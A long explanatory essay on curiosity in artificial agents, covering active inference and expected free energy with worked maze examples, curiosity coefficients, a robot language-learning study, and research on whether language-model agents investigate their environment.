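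Complexity is how far the belief has moved from where it started, and accuracy is how well the new belief explains the observation. Suppose one of two arms of a maze is correct, with equal odds. The correct arm gives a reward 90% of the time, and the other arm gives one 10% of the time. An agent visits the left arm and finds a reward. If it still gives the left arm a 50% chance of being correct, complexity is 0 and free energy is 1.204. If it raises that chance to 90%, complexity rises to 0.368, but accuracy improves by more, so free energy falls to 0.693. That equals the surprise of the reward, so no other belief could give a lower free energy.

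To choose a plan, the agent has to consider observations that it has not made yet, and it needs goals. Active inference writes goals as a probability distribution over observations, $\tilde p(y)$, in which the preferred observations are the probable ones. The expected free energy of a plan $\pi$, in the form used by Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, is

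$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{q(y,s\mid\pi)}\big[\ln q(s\mid\pi) - \ln \tilde p(y,s)\big], \qquad \tilde p(y,s) = \tilde p(y)\,q(s\mid y,\pi).$$

Substituting the second expression into the first gives the usual decomposition:

$$G(\pi) = -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(y\mid\pi)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s\mid y,\pi)\,\|\,q(s\mid\pi)\big)\Big]}_{\text{epistemic value}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(y\mid\pi)}\big[\ln\tilde p(y)\big]}_{\text{pragmatic value}}.$$

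Epistemic value is the expected information gain about the hidden state. Pragmatic value is the expected log preference. Both have a minus sign, so a plan with a low $G$ is informative, likely to lead to preferred outcomes, or both. The same total can also be split into risk and ambiguity:

$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(y\mid\pi)\,\|\,\tilde p(y)\big)}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(s\mid\pi)}\big[H(Y\mid s)\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}.$$

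Risk is the mismatch between the observations the agent predicts and those it prefers. Ambiguity is how unpredictable the observations would be even if the agent knew the hidden state. This form explains why a television showing static does not attract the agent. If the agent has no preference among pictures, the variety of the static lowers the risk and raises the ambiguity by the same amount.

### A maze with a cue

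Now add a cue to the two-armed maze, at a separate location, which always shows which arm is correct. The agent's log preferences are +2 for a reward, −2 for an arm without one and 0 for either reading of the cue, so its preference distribution makes a reward about 55 times as probable as no reward. The cue removes all uncertainty between two equally likely arms, which is worth $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats. Visiting an arm blind gives weaker evidence, because the correct arm sometimes fails to pay and the wrong arm sometimes pays. It is worth

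$$0.693 - \big(-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1\big) = 0.693 - 0.325 = 0.368 \text{ nats}.$$

That is the same 0.531 bits as the assistant's question in the first section. The expected preference of a blind visit is 0, because a reward is as likely as no reward. For a visit after the cue, it is $0.9\times 2 - 0.1\times 2 = 1.6$.

| Move | Epistemic value | Pragmatic value | $G$ | Risk | Ambiguity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
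| Read the cue | 0.693 | 0 | −0.693 | 1.561 | 0 |
| Visit an arm blind | 0.368 | 0 | −0.368 | 1.561 | 0.325 |
| Visit the correct arm after the cue | 0 | 1.6 | −1.6 | 0.329 | 0.325 |

Risk and ambiguity add up to $G$ plus 2.254 in every row. The constant 2.254 turns the log preferences into proper probabilities and does not affect the ranking.

The information term matters here because a plan in active inference is a fixed sequence of actions, such as "read the cue, then go left". Before the agent has read the cue, going left is correct half the time, so this plan has an expected preference of 0, the same as a blind visit. An agent that counted only preferences would have no reason to read the cue. With the information term, it reads the cue first, scores its plans again and then picks the arm worth 1.6. An agent that could plan with a rule, such as "go where the cue points", would not need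 the term. It would put the cue's value of information at 1.6 because reading the cue leads to a better choice.

Expected free energy reduces to two older objectives in special cases. If the agent likes all outcomes equally, pragmatic value is the same for every plan, so the agent maximises expected information gain, as in experimental design. If every plan would teach the agent the same amount, or nothing at all, it maximises expected utility, with the log preference as its utility.

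Between these limits, the balance depends on how strong the preferences are. Suppose a faint smell makes the left arm 70% likely to be correct, and the agent looks one move ahead. Going left has an expected preference of 0.640 and yields 0.316 nats, a total of 0.956. Reading the cue yields 0.611 nats, so the agent goes left. If its preferences were a quarter as strong, at +0.5 and −0.5, going left would total 0.476 and the agent would read the cue.

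### Hidden states and model parameters

An agent can be uncertain about the situation it is in or about how its world works. Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues, in *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* (2019), give each kind of uncertainty its own information term:

$$G(\pi) = -\,EIG_{\theta}(\pi) - EIG_{s}(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_{q(y\mid\pi)}\big[\ln \tilde p(y)\big].$$

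Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the agent's model, such as how often an arm gives a reward, and $s$ for the current hidden state, such as which arm is correct today. In one of their examples, whether a cup of tea has milk in it is a question about a hidden state, and what milky tea tastes like is a question about parameters.

In their first simulation, which had no cue, a rat chose between a safe arm with a small reward (log preference 2) and a risky arm that held either a large reward (4) or nothing (−2). On preferences alone, the risky arm is better if it holds the large reward more than two thirds of the time, but the rat began without knowing how often it did. When the true probability was 50%, the rat tried the risky arm for about ten trials and then settled on the safe one. When it was 75%, the rat kept choosing the risky arm. When the parameter term was removed and the rat's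 choices had little randomness, it never discovered that the risky arm was better.

The rat's estimate was 50% both before the first trial and after the tenth. It could learn from trying the risky arm at first, when it had almost no evidence for that estimate, but had little left to learn once it was confident that the arm was simply unpredictable. An agent can therefore be drawn to an option or put off by it at the same estimated probability, depending on how sure it is of the estimate.

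Schwartenbeck and colleagues then compared an agent that sought only information about parameters, one that sought only information about states, and one that explored at random. Each ran through 100 simulated experiments of 32 trials. When the risky arm gave its reward 85% of the time and there was no cue, the parameter-seeking agent quickly learned to choose it. The state-seeking agent kept taking the safe reward, because it had no hidden state to investigate and the ambiguity term counted against the risky arm. The state-seeking agent collected the most reward when the risky arm's chance of a reward changed at random from trial to trial between 75% and 25%, with a cue showing which applied. It read the cue every time, and nothing learned in one trial helped in the next. When the odds stayed the same throughout, both information-seeking agents did well.

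For an assistant, what the current user wants today is a hidden state, while how reliably users' replies reflect what they want is a parameter. Asking about the hidden state can improve the answer this user is about to get. Experimenting to learn the parameter takes this user's time but mostly benefits later users. An agent that adds the two information-gain terms together does not distinguish between these cases.

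Some evidence from animals fits the idea that information has a value of its own. Pigeons prefer an option that gives two pellets and signals the amount in advance over one that gives three pellets without a signal, even though they cannot use the signal. The sum in the formula implies that this preference should be equally strong for large and small rewards, but Blanchard and colleagues found that monkeys cared more about advance information when the water reward was larger. Schwartenbeck and colleagues could reproduce this finding only by making the simulated animal's choices less random as the rewards grew. They chose this adjustment after seeing the finding, so the match is weak support for the theory.

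They also point out that their model does not make information more valuable when there is more time to use it, although experiments on human exploration show that people value it more in that case. The delivery robot in the first section should test the new route if it has a hundred trips ahead, but not if it has only one. A bonus measured in nats is the same in both cases.

### Does curiosity follow from first principles?

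The larger claim for expected free energy is that its information term follows from the theory. Millidge and colleagues set out the usual argument, which starts from the free-energy principle that any system that keeps itself in existence acts to minimise free energy. Such an agent must expect to choose plans that keep its free energy low, since otherwise it would not be minimising free energy. Because the future is uncertain, it has to minimise the expected value. The argument assumes that $G$ is the right expression for free energy in the future.

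Millidge and colleagues dispute this assumption. The variational free energy compares the generative model with the agent's belief after an observation. They keep that comparison, average over future observations, and get what they call the free energy of the future:

$$F_{\text{fut}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{q(y,s\mid\pi)}\big[\ln q(s\mid y,\pi) - \ln\tilde p(y,s)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln\tilde p(y\mid s)\big] + EIG_s(\pi).$$

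The only change from $G$ is in the first logarithm, where $G$ has the belief before the observation, $q(s\mid\pi)$. But the information term now has a plus sign, and the agent minimises the total, so the term counts against learning. It is the complexity term from perception, which likewise penalises a belief for moving. Subtracting the definitions gives

$$G(\pi) = F_{\text{fut}}(\pi) - EIG_s(\pi).$$

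On this account, minimizing the expected free energy $G$ makes an agent curious because the definition of $G$ subtracts the information gain. The subtraction also creates a problem by preventing $G$ from being an upper bound on expected surprise. The variational free energy is never below the surprise, so lowering it limits the surprise. Likewise, $F_{\text{fut}}$ is never below the expected surprise of future observations, measured against the agent's preferences. But if the agent's beliefs are accurate, $G$ is below that expected surprise by the information gain. The agent can then lower $G$ by learning more while its expected surprise stays the same.

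The first term of $F_{\text{fut}}$ can reward the same information that the penalty discourages, so the agent does not always avoid information. In the maze, where the preferences are about observations, the two effects cancel exactly. Adding the information gain back to each $G$ in the table gives 0 for both the cue and the blind visit, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. This indifference is enough to undermine the derivation, because it shows that an agent can minimise free energy into the future without being curious.

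Defenders also derive expected free energy from a more general quantity, the Gibbs free energy, using the physics of systems that settle into a steady state. Millidge and colleagues reply that this leaves unexplained why an agent should minimise the Gibbs free energy. Their analysis treats time as a series of separate steps, but the free-energy principle was first stated for continuous time, and they accept that curiosity might have a principled origin there. They also don't object to using $G$ in practice.

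Their own proposal is to minimise the divergence between what the agent predicts and what it wants, taken over observations and hidden states together:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(y,s\mid\pi)\,\|\,\tilde p(y,s)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{q(s\mid\pi)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(y\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde p(y)\big)\Big] - EIG_s(\pi).$$

This expression has the same information term as $G$ and a clear meaning. However, its first term favours unpredictable observations, and when the agent's beliefs are exact, the expression equals the risk. In the maze, the risk is 1.561 for both the cue and the blind visit, so this agent is indifferent between them too. If it had no preferences, it would choose the observations that were hardest to predict, which is the noisy-TV problem again. The ambiguity term in $G$ prevents this, and that may be a better reason to use $G$ than its disputed derivation.

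### When every action is equally informative

An objective can contain an information term and still produce no curiosity. Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries proved this for linear-Gaussian models, a standard choice in tracking and control, in which the state changes by simple addition and all errors follow normal distributions. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, explains the reason. If the agent's uncertainty about its position has variance $\Sigma$ and its sensor has noise variance $R$, one observation of the position is worth

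$$EIG = \tfrac12\ln\frac{\Sigma + R}{R}.$$

The formula does not include the agent's expected position. In such a model, an action changes the expected position but not the two variances, so every action is expected to yield the same amount of information. Information gain therefore doesn't affect the agent's choice of action, which depends only on its goals.

Corva restores the effect by letting the sensor's noise depend on the agent's position. Suppose $\Sigma = 2$ and the agent can stay at position 0 or move to position 2. With $R = 1$ everywhere, an observation at either position gives $\tfrac12\ln 3 = 0.55$ nats. With $R = 1 + x^2$ at position $x$, the noise is still 1 at position 0 but 5 at position 2, where an observation gives only $\tfrac12\ln\tfrac75 = 0.17$ nats. Staying is now about three times as informative as moving. A person similarly walks closer to a sign to read it.

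The result holds for a single sensor reading whenever the agent can reach places with different noise levels. With several readings at once, there are rare exceptions in which one sensor gets worse by exactly as much as another gets better, so the total stays constant. The proof also assumes a simplified agent that represents its beliefs as a normal distribution and uses the noise level at its expected position. Exact beliefs would have a more complicated shape, and Corva leaves that case open.

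Control engineers have known a version of this since the 1960s and 1970s. They say an action has a dual effect when it changes both the state and how well the controller will know the state. An agent's curiosity therefore depends on its model as well as its objective. If a designer models all observations as equally reliable, the agent has no reason to look for better ones.

### How much curiosity is enough

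In the maze, weakening the preferences made the agent more curious. Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, use a version of expected free energy in which the curiosity coefficient $\beta$ controls this balance openly. At each step $t$ the agent chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\beta_t\, EIG_t(a) - \mathbb{E}\big[h_t(y)\mid a\big],$$

where $h_t(y)$ is its estimate of the regret, meaning how far outcome $y$ falls short of what it should achieve. Setting the log preference to $-h_t(y)/\beta_t$ gives the same ranking as $G$, so a large $\beta$ corresponds to weak preferences.

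They prove two results, one about learning the truth and one about performance. Both require the same minimum level of curiosity:

$$\beta_t \;\ge\; \min_{a}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[h_t(y)\mid a]}{EIG_t(a)}.$$

The agent must have some action whose information, multiplied by $\beta_t$, at least equals its expected regret. If $\beta_t$ is too low for this, the agent may keep repeating an action that looks good but gives it no new information.

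The learning result concerns an agent choosing among separate hypotheses, one of which is true. Its initial uncertainty is $H_0$, its largest coefficient is $\bar\beta$, and $A$ is a gap in predicted regret: on average, the wrong hypotheses must predict at least $A$ more regret than the true one for the actions it takes. The expected probability on wrong hypotheses then falls to $\varepsilon$ within

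$$T = \frac{\bar\beta\, H_0}{A\,\varepsilon}$$

steps. With four equally likely hypotheses ($H_0 = 1.386$ nats), $\bar\beta = 2$, $A = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that is 111 steps. Doubling the coefficient doubles the figure to 222.

The proof limits the average over all $T$ steps, so it guarantees that the belief is this accurate at some step, but not necessarily at the last one. The condition on $A$ is demanding, because it fails if the wrong hypotheses predict outcomes as good as the true one does, even when the agent could easily tell them apart from its observations. As the agent learns, less information remains to be gained, so the required $\beta_t$ keeps rising unless the expected regret of some informative action also falls.

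The performance result is for an agent searching for the best input to an unknown smooth function. With high probability, its total regret after $T$ steps satisfies

$$R_T \le \bar\beta\,\rho_T + L\big(\sqrt{\zeta_T} + 0.80\big)\sqrt{C\,T\rho_T} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} B_t.$$

Here $\rho_T$ is the most information that any $T$ measurements could provide, $L$ is how sharply regret changes with the outcome, and $B_t$ is the largest error in the agent's estimate of regret. $C$ depends on the measurement noise, and $\zeta_T$ depends on how certain the guarantee has to be. Li and colleagues describe this as bounded regret, but the bound grows with $T$. If it grows more slowly than $T$, the average regret per step approaches zero. If the agent's idea of its goal is always off by 0.1, the last term alone is $0.1\,T$, so the bound on average regret can't fall below 0.1, however curious the agent is about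 everything else.

The coefficient acts as a penalty in both results. In a simple search task, Li and colleagues tried values of 0.3, 1, 3 and 6, and found that regret was lowest with little curiosity and increased at the high end. They also simulated three tasks involving chemical plumes: locating a source, estimating the wind, and identifying which of several sources were active. The sensor readings carried less information about the answer in each successive task, so the agent needed a larger coefficient. Setting the coefficient too high made the agent's estimates worse, even though the agent was gathering information for its own sake. These experiments used five runs per setting, so they illustrate the trade-off but don't measure it precisely.

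### Adjusting the coefficient during a task

The right coefficient depends on the task and on how much the agent already knows, so a fixed value is hard to choose in advance. In *Pragmatic Curiosity*, Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026) recalculate it at each step as the product of two numbers. The first is a typical ratio of expected regret to information gain among the actions from which the agent would learn something. The second is the share of the agent's original uncertainty that remains, multiplied by an adjustable constant. If the typical action has an expected regret of 0.6 and an information gain of 0.3 nats, the first number is 2. With half of the uncertainty left and the constant set to 1, the second number is 0.5, so the coefficient is 1. Fixed limits keep the coefficient from becoming too large or too small.

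The first tests again used simulated plumes. An agent took eight readings from 400 possible locations and then made a decision, such as where to send a response team. Its score combined information gain with the expected improvement in that decision, which is the value of information as the first section uses the term. So even with $\beta = 0$, the agent gathered information that could help it decide.

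| Task | Best fixed coefficient | Result of the adaptive schedule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Locating a source despite a misleading initial belief | 0.1 | Lowest final risk |
| Sending a team where mistakes cost more in some places | 0 | Among the best methods |
| Choosing which of several sources to repair | 5 | Worse than strong fixed curiosity |

In the second task, wanting information for its own sake gave no benefit beyond wanting it for the decision. In the third, the agent had to keep looking for weak sources that it thought unlikely but that mattered a great deal, and the schedule reduced its curiosity too early. The schedule's main advantage was that it needed less tuning. Across the settings Li and colleagues tried, 44% of the adaptive versions came within 5% of the best result for the task, compared with 20% of the fixed ones. However, the schedule does not enforce the minimum in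 the two theorems, because its second factor can lower the coefficient below it.

They also tested the approach on a problem where the goal was unknown. In a simulated power grid, the agent had to balance cost, fairness, priority services and resilience, and it learned the right balance by asking which of two outcomes was better. Without any information terms, the best design it found had an average preference score of −1.953. Adding a term for information about the preferences raised the score to 5.919. Adding another for information about how the grid behaved left the score about the same, at 5.859. However, a fixed formula gave the answers, and real people may be inconsistent or get tired of comparing options.

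### A robot that learns to follow commands

In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) asked whether curiosity helps a robot connect words with actions. Their simulated robot looked like a small truck crane, with two wheels, a jointed arm, 16 touch sensors and a camera of 16 by 16 pixels. It received commands such as "push left the red pillar", made from six verbs, six colours and five objects, for a total of 180 possible commands. They trained it on 60 of these and tested it on the other 120.

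In each attempt the robot had 30 steps to carry out its command and earn a reward. Whenever it achieved any possible goal, even the wrong one, a simulated tutor named what it had done. The researchers trained and compared ten robots with no curiosity, ten that were curious about what they saw, touched and felt in their joints, and ten that were also curious about the tutor's words.

After 60,000 training attempts, the fully curious robots carried out 85.1% of the commands they had never trained on, while the robots without curiosity managed 41%. Robots that were curious only about their senses scored in between. With twice the training, the robots without curiosity reached 80.8%, so curiosity made learning roughly twice as fast but was not essential in the long run.

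Vocabulary size made at least as much difference. With four verbs, four colours and three objects, fully curious robots' success rate on new commands fell to 29%, although they had again trained on a third of the combinations. In another test, the researchers swapped the meanings of two commands. The robots got these exceptions right 51% of the time on average, but individual robots ranged from 5% to 90%. Nine of the ten did well at first, then got worse, then recovered. Children similarly say "went", later switch to "goed", and finally return to "went".

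The study is less distinct from reinforcement learning than its theory suggests. The robot did not work out the expected free energy of each plan. It used an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, with this reward at each step:

$$r_t = e_t + \eta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_t)\,\|\,p(z_t)\big) + \alpha\,H(a_t).$$

Here $e_t$ is the reward for success, $p(z_t)$ and $q(z_t)$ are the robot's estimates of its situation before and after an observation, and $H(a_t)$ measures how varied its movements are. The middle term, with coefficient $\eta$, is curiosity. Like the version in Dreamer described in the previous section, it rewards information about the current situation, so it has no built-in protection against an endless source of random events. It also rewarded the fully curious robots for getting the tutor to say something they had not predicted, which harmed no one here because the tutor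 was a program.

### Compared with an information bonus

VIME adds an information bonus to the reward, which already gives an agent a weighted sum of information and success. Active inference expresses both parts in nats, but the designer still decides how much weight curiosity gets when choosing the preferences. A log preference of +2 for a reward is no more natural than +0.5, and in the maze with the faint smell, that choice determined whether the agent read the cue.

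The more useful addition is the attention to hidden states. VIME rewards an agent for learning the rules of its environment, and that reward fades once the agent knows them. Even an assistant that understood people in general perfectly would not know what each new user wanted. Active inference gives it a reason to find out every time, and the ambiguity term favours observations that make the answer clear. Reinforcement learning can include the same term, as the robot study did, but many of its best-known curiosity methods leave it out.

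An active inference agent also estimates how much information an action will provide before taking it. A reinforcement-learning agent usually has to receive a bonus before it learns which actions lead to one, which is a drawback when the action is an intrusive question or a dangerous movement. Looking ahead only helps if the agent's model is good enough to predict what it will learn, and some claims about the safety of active inference depend on that assumption. Planning ahead also takes a lot of computation. An agent with four possible actions has more than a million plans of ten steps, and for each one it must consider the observations that might follow. Tinker and colleagues avoided this computation by training the robot to choose actions directly, but gave up the step-by-step planning that distinguishes active inference.

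## Whether language-model agents are curious

A language model is a neural network that takes a text as input and gives a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Training sets the network's weights, which stay fixed while people use the model. To turn the model into an agent, developers put it in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes a command, a program runs it, and the loop adds the result to the model's context, which is the text it processes next. Whatever the agent finds out during a task has to go into this context, which has a maximum length.

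Amayuelas and colleagues argue that language-model agents explore by sampling, not from curiosity. Developers can make an agent explore more widely by raising the temperature, which makes its choice of words more random. They can also generate many answers and keep the best, search through a tree of reasoning steps, or add retrieved documents to the context. These methods change the model's input or how the developer selects from its output, but not the function that turns a context into probabilities. Amayuelas and colleagues want to reserve the word "curiosity" for agents whose predictions about their environment improve as they act, and that choose their actions to bring about that improvement.

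### Five requirements

They turn this into five requirements and suggest behavioural tests for four of them.

| Requirement | What the agent must do | Proposed test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predict the environment | Predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions | Get a prediction before each action and score it against the result |
| Update from interaction | Improve those predictions during the task because of what it observes | Compare its errors on new cases with those of an agent that did not get the observations |
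| Act to learn | Prefer actions that it expects to improve its predictions | Offer actions of similar value to the task, check that it takes the more informative one, then remove the intrinsic reward and check that the preference disappears |
| Retain the improvement | Still have the benefit after the observations have left its context | Clear the context and check that accuracy survives, then clear the agent's stored state as well and check that it does not |
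| Choose what to investigate | Set its own questions | None |

An agent that meets the first four criteria is curious within a domain that someone else has chosen. Open-ended curiosity requires the fifth, and Amayuelas and colleagues know of no system that fully meets it. The research systems The AI Scientist and AlphaEvolve generate their own hypotheses or programs, but people supply the problem and the scoring method.

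The two agents from the first section that investigate a new material show what the requirements add. Suppose one of 16 impurities makes the material brittle, and each agent can make samples that leave out any combination of them. An agent that tests one impurity at a time, in arbitrary order, gains an average of 0.337 bits from its first experiment and needs 8.4 experiments on average. An agent that predicts each experiment's result under all 16 hypotheses will see that leaving out half of the impurities yields 1 bit, and by halving the remaining candidates each time, it needs only four experiments.

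An agent that investigates only when the answer would help with its task fails the test for acting to learn, because it has no preference between two actions of equal value to the task. The test therefore detects terminal curiosity, as defined in the first section, but misses instrumental curiosity. An assistant that questions users only when it needs the answer would fail, though that may be all that most users want. An ordinary language model also has no separate intrinsic reward to remove, so testers could run only half of the test on it. Amayuelas and colleagues conclude only that curiosity "has not been demonstrated" in systems whose workings nobody can inspect.

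### Learning from the context

One objection is that a language model does learn during a task, since its predictions are usually better after it has read fifty experimental results. Some researchers describe this in-context learning as a form of Bayesian inference, in which training supplies a range of possible explanations and each new example shifts probability towards those that fit. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that in-context learning can meet the first two requirements. They reply that better predictions do not by themselves make an agent choose informative actions, and that the improvement is lost once the observations drop out of the context.

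The reply about actions is sound, but the emphasis on fixed weights is misplaced. The observer of the cat-and-dog screen in the section on reinforcement learning also follows a fixed rule. After seeing $k$ cats in $n$ looks, it assigns a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$ to the next picture being a cat, so nine cats in ten looks raise that probability from 50% to 83%. The observer learns even though the rule never changes, because the rule's input includes everything the observer has seen.

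Elmoznino and colleagues rely on this kind of learning. They froze a sequence model and trained a separate policy to choose the actions from which the frozen model would learn the most. The resulting policies explored well even when some observations were noisy, as described in the section on reinforcement learning. In the noise-free version of Mastermind, rewards computed with the frozen model worked about as well as rewards from exact Bayesian calculation.

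A system with fixed weights can predict, update its predictions and act to learn, but this result relied on a purpose-built reward and a frozen model trained specifically on random examples of the same kind of problem. Elmoznino and colleagues note that large general-purpose models are often poorly calibrated as Bayesian predictors, and that extra context helps less as the context grows. They suggest that an agent might need occasional weight updates to keep what it has learned over a long period.

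An agent can partly solve the memory problem by writing its conclusions to a file and reading them later. Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that popular memory systems store items such as notes on past failures or useful code, and have no component that scores predictions about the environment. They also say that no prompt could make in-context learning meet the requirements of acting to learn and retaining the improvement. This seems too strong for acting to learn, because a developer could instruct an agent to list rival hypotheses, predict what each experiment would show under each of them, and run the experiment that best separates them. The agent's choices would then depend on what it expected to learn, and the proposed tests could show how well it did this.

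### Finding information and ignoring it

A second objection is that agents with tools already interact with a real environment. They run a program, read the error message and try something else. Amayuelas and colleagues reply that interaction is necessary for curiosity but not sufficient, and cite an experiment in which agents found very useful information but did not use it.

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted a complete solution to each task in three test sets, in a place where the agent was likely to come across it. In Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software), the solution was a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents handle everyday jobs such as email through simulated apps, it was an extra command listed in the help text. The researchers ran three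 models ten times on each task and counted how often the solution appeared in the agent's context and how often the agent then opened or ran it.

| Tasks | Solution appeared | Agent opened or ran it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% of runs | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

The help text for one AppWorld command read "returns the complete solution to this task". The model gpt-oss-120b had this text in its context in 97.5% of runs but used the command in 0.5%. On SWE-Bench, agents opened a file named "SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md" in only 7% of runs.

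The agents' written reasoning gives little sign that they ignored the solution because they thought the file was a trap or that using it would be cheating. Engländer and colleagues had another language model review the reasoning in the runs where agents ignored the solution. It found no run in which an agent suspected a trap, and at most 5% in which an agent said it would rather solve the task itself. Usually the reasoning never mentioned the solution, or mentioned it only in passing. This evidence is not conclusive, because written reasoning can leave out what drives a model's choice. The agents were able to use the file, since gpt-oss-120b did so in 95% of runs when instructed to.

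Temperature had no effect on this behaviour anywhere between 0 and 1, which supports the claim that more random sampling does not amount to more curiosity. With gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench, moving from low to high reasoning effort raised use of the solution from 11% to 37%. A message prompting the agent to reflect, sent when the file first appeared, raised it further to 53%. Giving agents a special tool for editing files made them investigate less, although they completed more tasks.

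Instructing agents to investigate every file also raised their success rate on the original Terminal-Bench tasks, which have no planted solutions, from 40% to 44.5%. This suggests that investigating files is useful in ordinary work.

The experiment supports the wider argument less strongly than Amayuelas and colleagues claim. It shows that these agents used the information they were looking for and often ignored information they had not expected. But it did not measure whether the agents' predictions improved, so it cannot show that they learned nothing from their tools. The models date from 2025, and reasoning effort had a large effect on the results, which is a reason to expect different figures from newer models.

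### Curiosity bonuses during training

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, which does change the weights. Amayuelas and colleagues reply that this training comes before use, so an agent in the middle of a task can't revise its weights in response to what it has just observed. That is true of standard training, but Elmoznino and colleagues showed that training can also produce a policy that explores well afterwards with its weights fixed. Amayuelas and colleagues concede that methods of this kind, known as meta-reinforcement learning, complicate their argument.

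A model's curiosity depends a lot on what its training rewards. Engländer and colleagues compared a model trained on AppWorld tasks with one trained on a broader range of command-line tasks. The AppWorld model solved more AppWorld tasks at the first attempt, 44% compared with 35%, but it used the planted solution in only 3.7% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the other model. They suspect that the successful examples in training almost never contain surprises, so a model learns to look for specific things and not to notice others. None of the three methods they tried for training agents to investigate worked, including one that removed files during a task and later restored them.

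Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, added a curiosity bonus to the training of a small model on mathematics problems. For an answer of $T$ words $o_1,\dots,o_T$ to question $q$, the bonus is the model's average surprise at its own words, and it adds to the ordinary reward $r$ up to a limit:

$$B = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(o_t\mid o_{<t},q), \qquad \tilde r = r + \omega\,\min\!\Big(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\,\alpha B\Big).$$

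Here $\pi$ gives the model's own probabilities, $\omega$ is the curiosity coefficient, $\alpha$ sets the scale and $\kappa$ sets the limit. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with $\omega=1$ and $\kappa=4$. A very unusual correct answer then earns 1.25 and a very unusual wrong one −0.75, while answers the model was sure of stay close to 1 and −1. Confident mistakes therefore get the largest penalty, and the limit keeps the reward for a wrong answer negative, however unusual the answer is.

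The bonus raised the average score on four mathematics benchmarks from 48.2 to 50.6. A constant $\omega$ produced no gain, and results were best when $\omega$ stayed high early in training and then dropped sharply. The bonus also helped with calibration. Under ordinary training, the model gradually became as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, but with the bonus it remained more confident in its right ones. An agent that cannot tell what it is unsure of has little basis for deciding what to investigate, so the better calibration may matter more for curiosity than the higher score.

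The method still doesn't meet the first requirement for curiosity. Amayuelas and colleagues object that the bonus measures how unusual an output is by the model's own estimate and involves no prediction about anything outside the model. The objection is fair for this bonus, but Dai and colleagues also tested another, which Amayuelas and colleagues do not discuss. In that version, up to 16 predictors estimate the reward an answer will earn, and the bonus is how much their estimates differ. This is closer to predicting the environment, since the reward comes from an outside check of the answer. With 16 predictors, it raised the average from 46.5 to 48.6. Both bonuses operate only during training, and neither gives the finished model a reason to investigate anything.

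### Systems built to investigate

A few systems do choose actions in order to learn from them. *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) describes one with three parts, called the Statistician, the Scientist and the Experimenter. The Statistician is a language model that predicts what will happen next in a simple text game, using a list of hypotheses about the game in its prompt. The Scientist, also a language model, proposes changes to the list. The system always accepts a change that makes the recent observations more probable, and sometimes accepts one that makes them less probable. For example, it has a 37% chance of accepting a change that lowers their log probability by 1. The Experimenter is a small network that plays the game and receives an intrinsic reward for finding events that the Statistician predicts badly.

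In the game, watering a seed grows a plant, one plant feeds a small animal, and two plants feed a large one. The table shows how often the correct result was among the Statistician's three most likely predictions after 400 rounds.

| How the system gathered evidence | Growing a plant | Growing a small animal | Growing a large animal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No hypotheses | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random actions | 18% | 0% | 4% |
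| Reward for prediction error | 74% | 2% | 29% |
| Reward for learning progress | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Learning progress, averaged within types of event | 40% | 2% | 8% |

Learning progress failed because measurements of it are noisy (see the section on reinforcement learning), and the Experimenter spent most of its time moving around. Prediction error worked because the complicated events in this game were also the hardest to predict. Levy and colleagues do not expect that to hold in richer environments. The test set had only 12, 6 and 3 examples of the three events.

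Amayuelas and colleagues present WorldLLM as an example of all four task-driven requirements. It meets them without changing the language models' weights, which is further evidence that fixed weights are not the obstacle. However, only the system as a whole meets them, because the part that chooses the actions is not a language model. The knowledge it retains is also fragile. When the researchers changed the wording of the game's descriptions, its accuracy on all three events fell to zero, because many of its hypotheses were examples copied from the old wording.

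Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, applied a similar idea to scientific data. Their system receives a dataset and no research question. A language model proposes a hypothesis, and other copies of it write and run the analysis. To measure the model's belief, the system asks it several times whether the hypothesis is true, both before and after it has the result. If 8 of 10 answers are "true" beforehand and 1 of 10 is "true" afterwards, the system represents the two beliefs as

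$$\mathrm{Beta}(9,3)\ \text{with mean } 0.75 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Beta}(10,12)\ \text{with mean } 0.45.$$

The information gain, which is the divergence between the prior and posterior distributions, is 3.5 bits. The system counts the result as a surprise because the mean has crossed 0.5, and it then explores hypotheses related to those that produced surprises.

With 500 hypotheses for each of 21 datasets, this search found 5% to 29% more surprising results than other search methods. People with advanced degrees in science or engineering were surprised by 67% of the results it counted as surprising. For three other searches, which looked for results that the model called surprising, interesting or useful, the figure was between 11% and 21%. But people rated the results of all four searches about equally interesting and equally useful.

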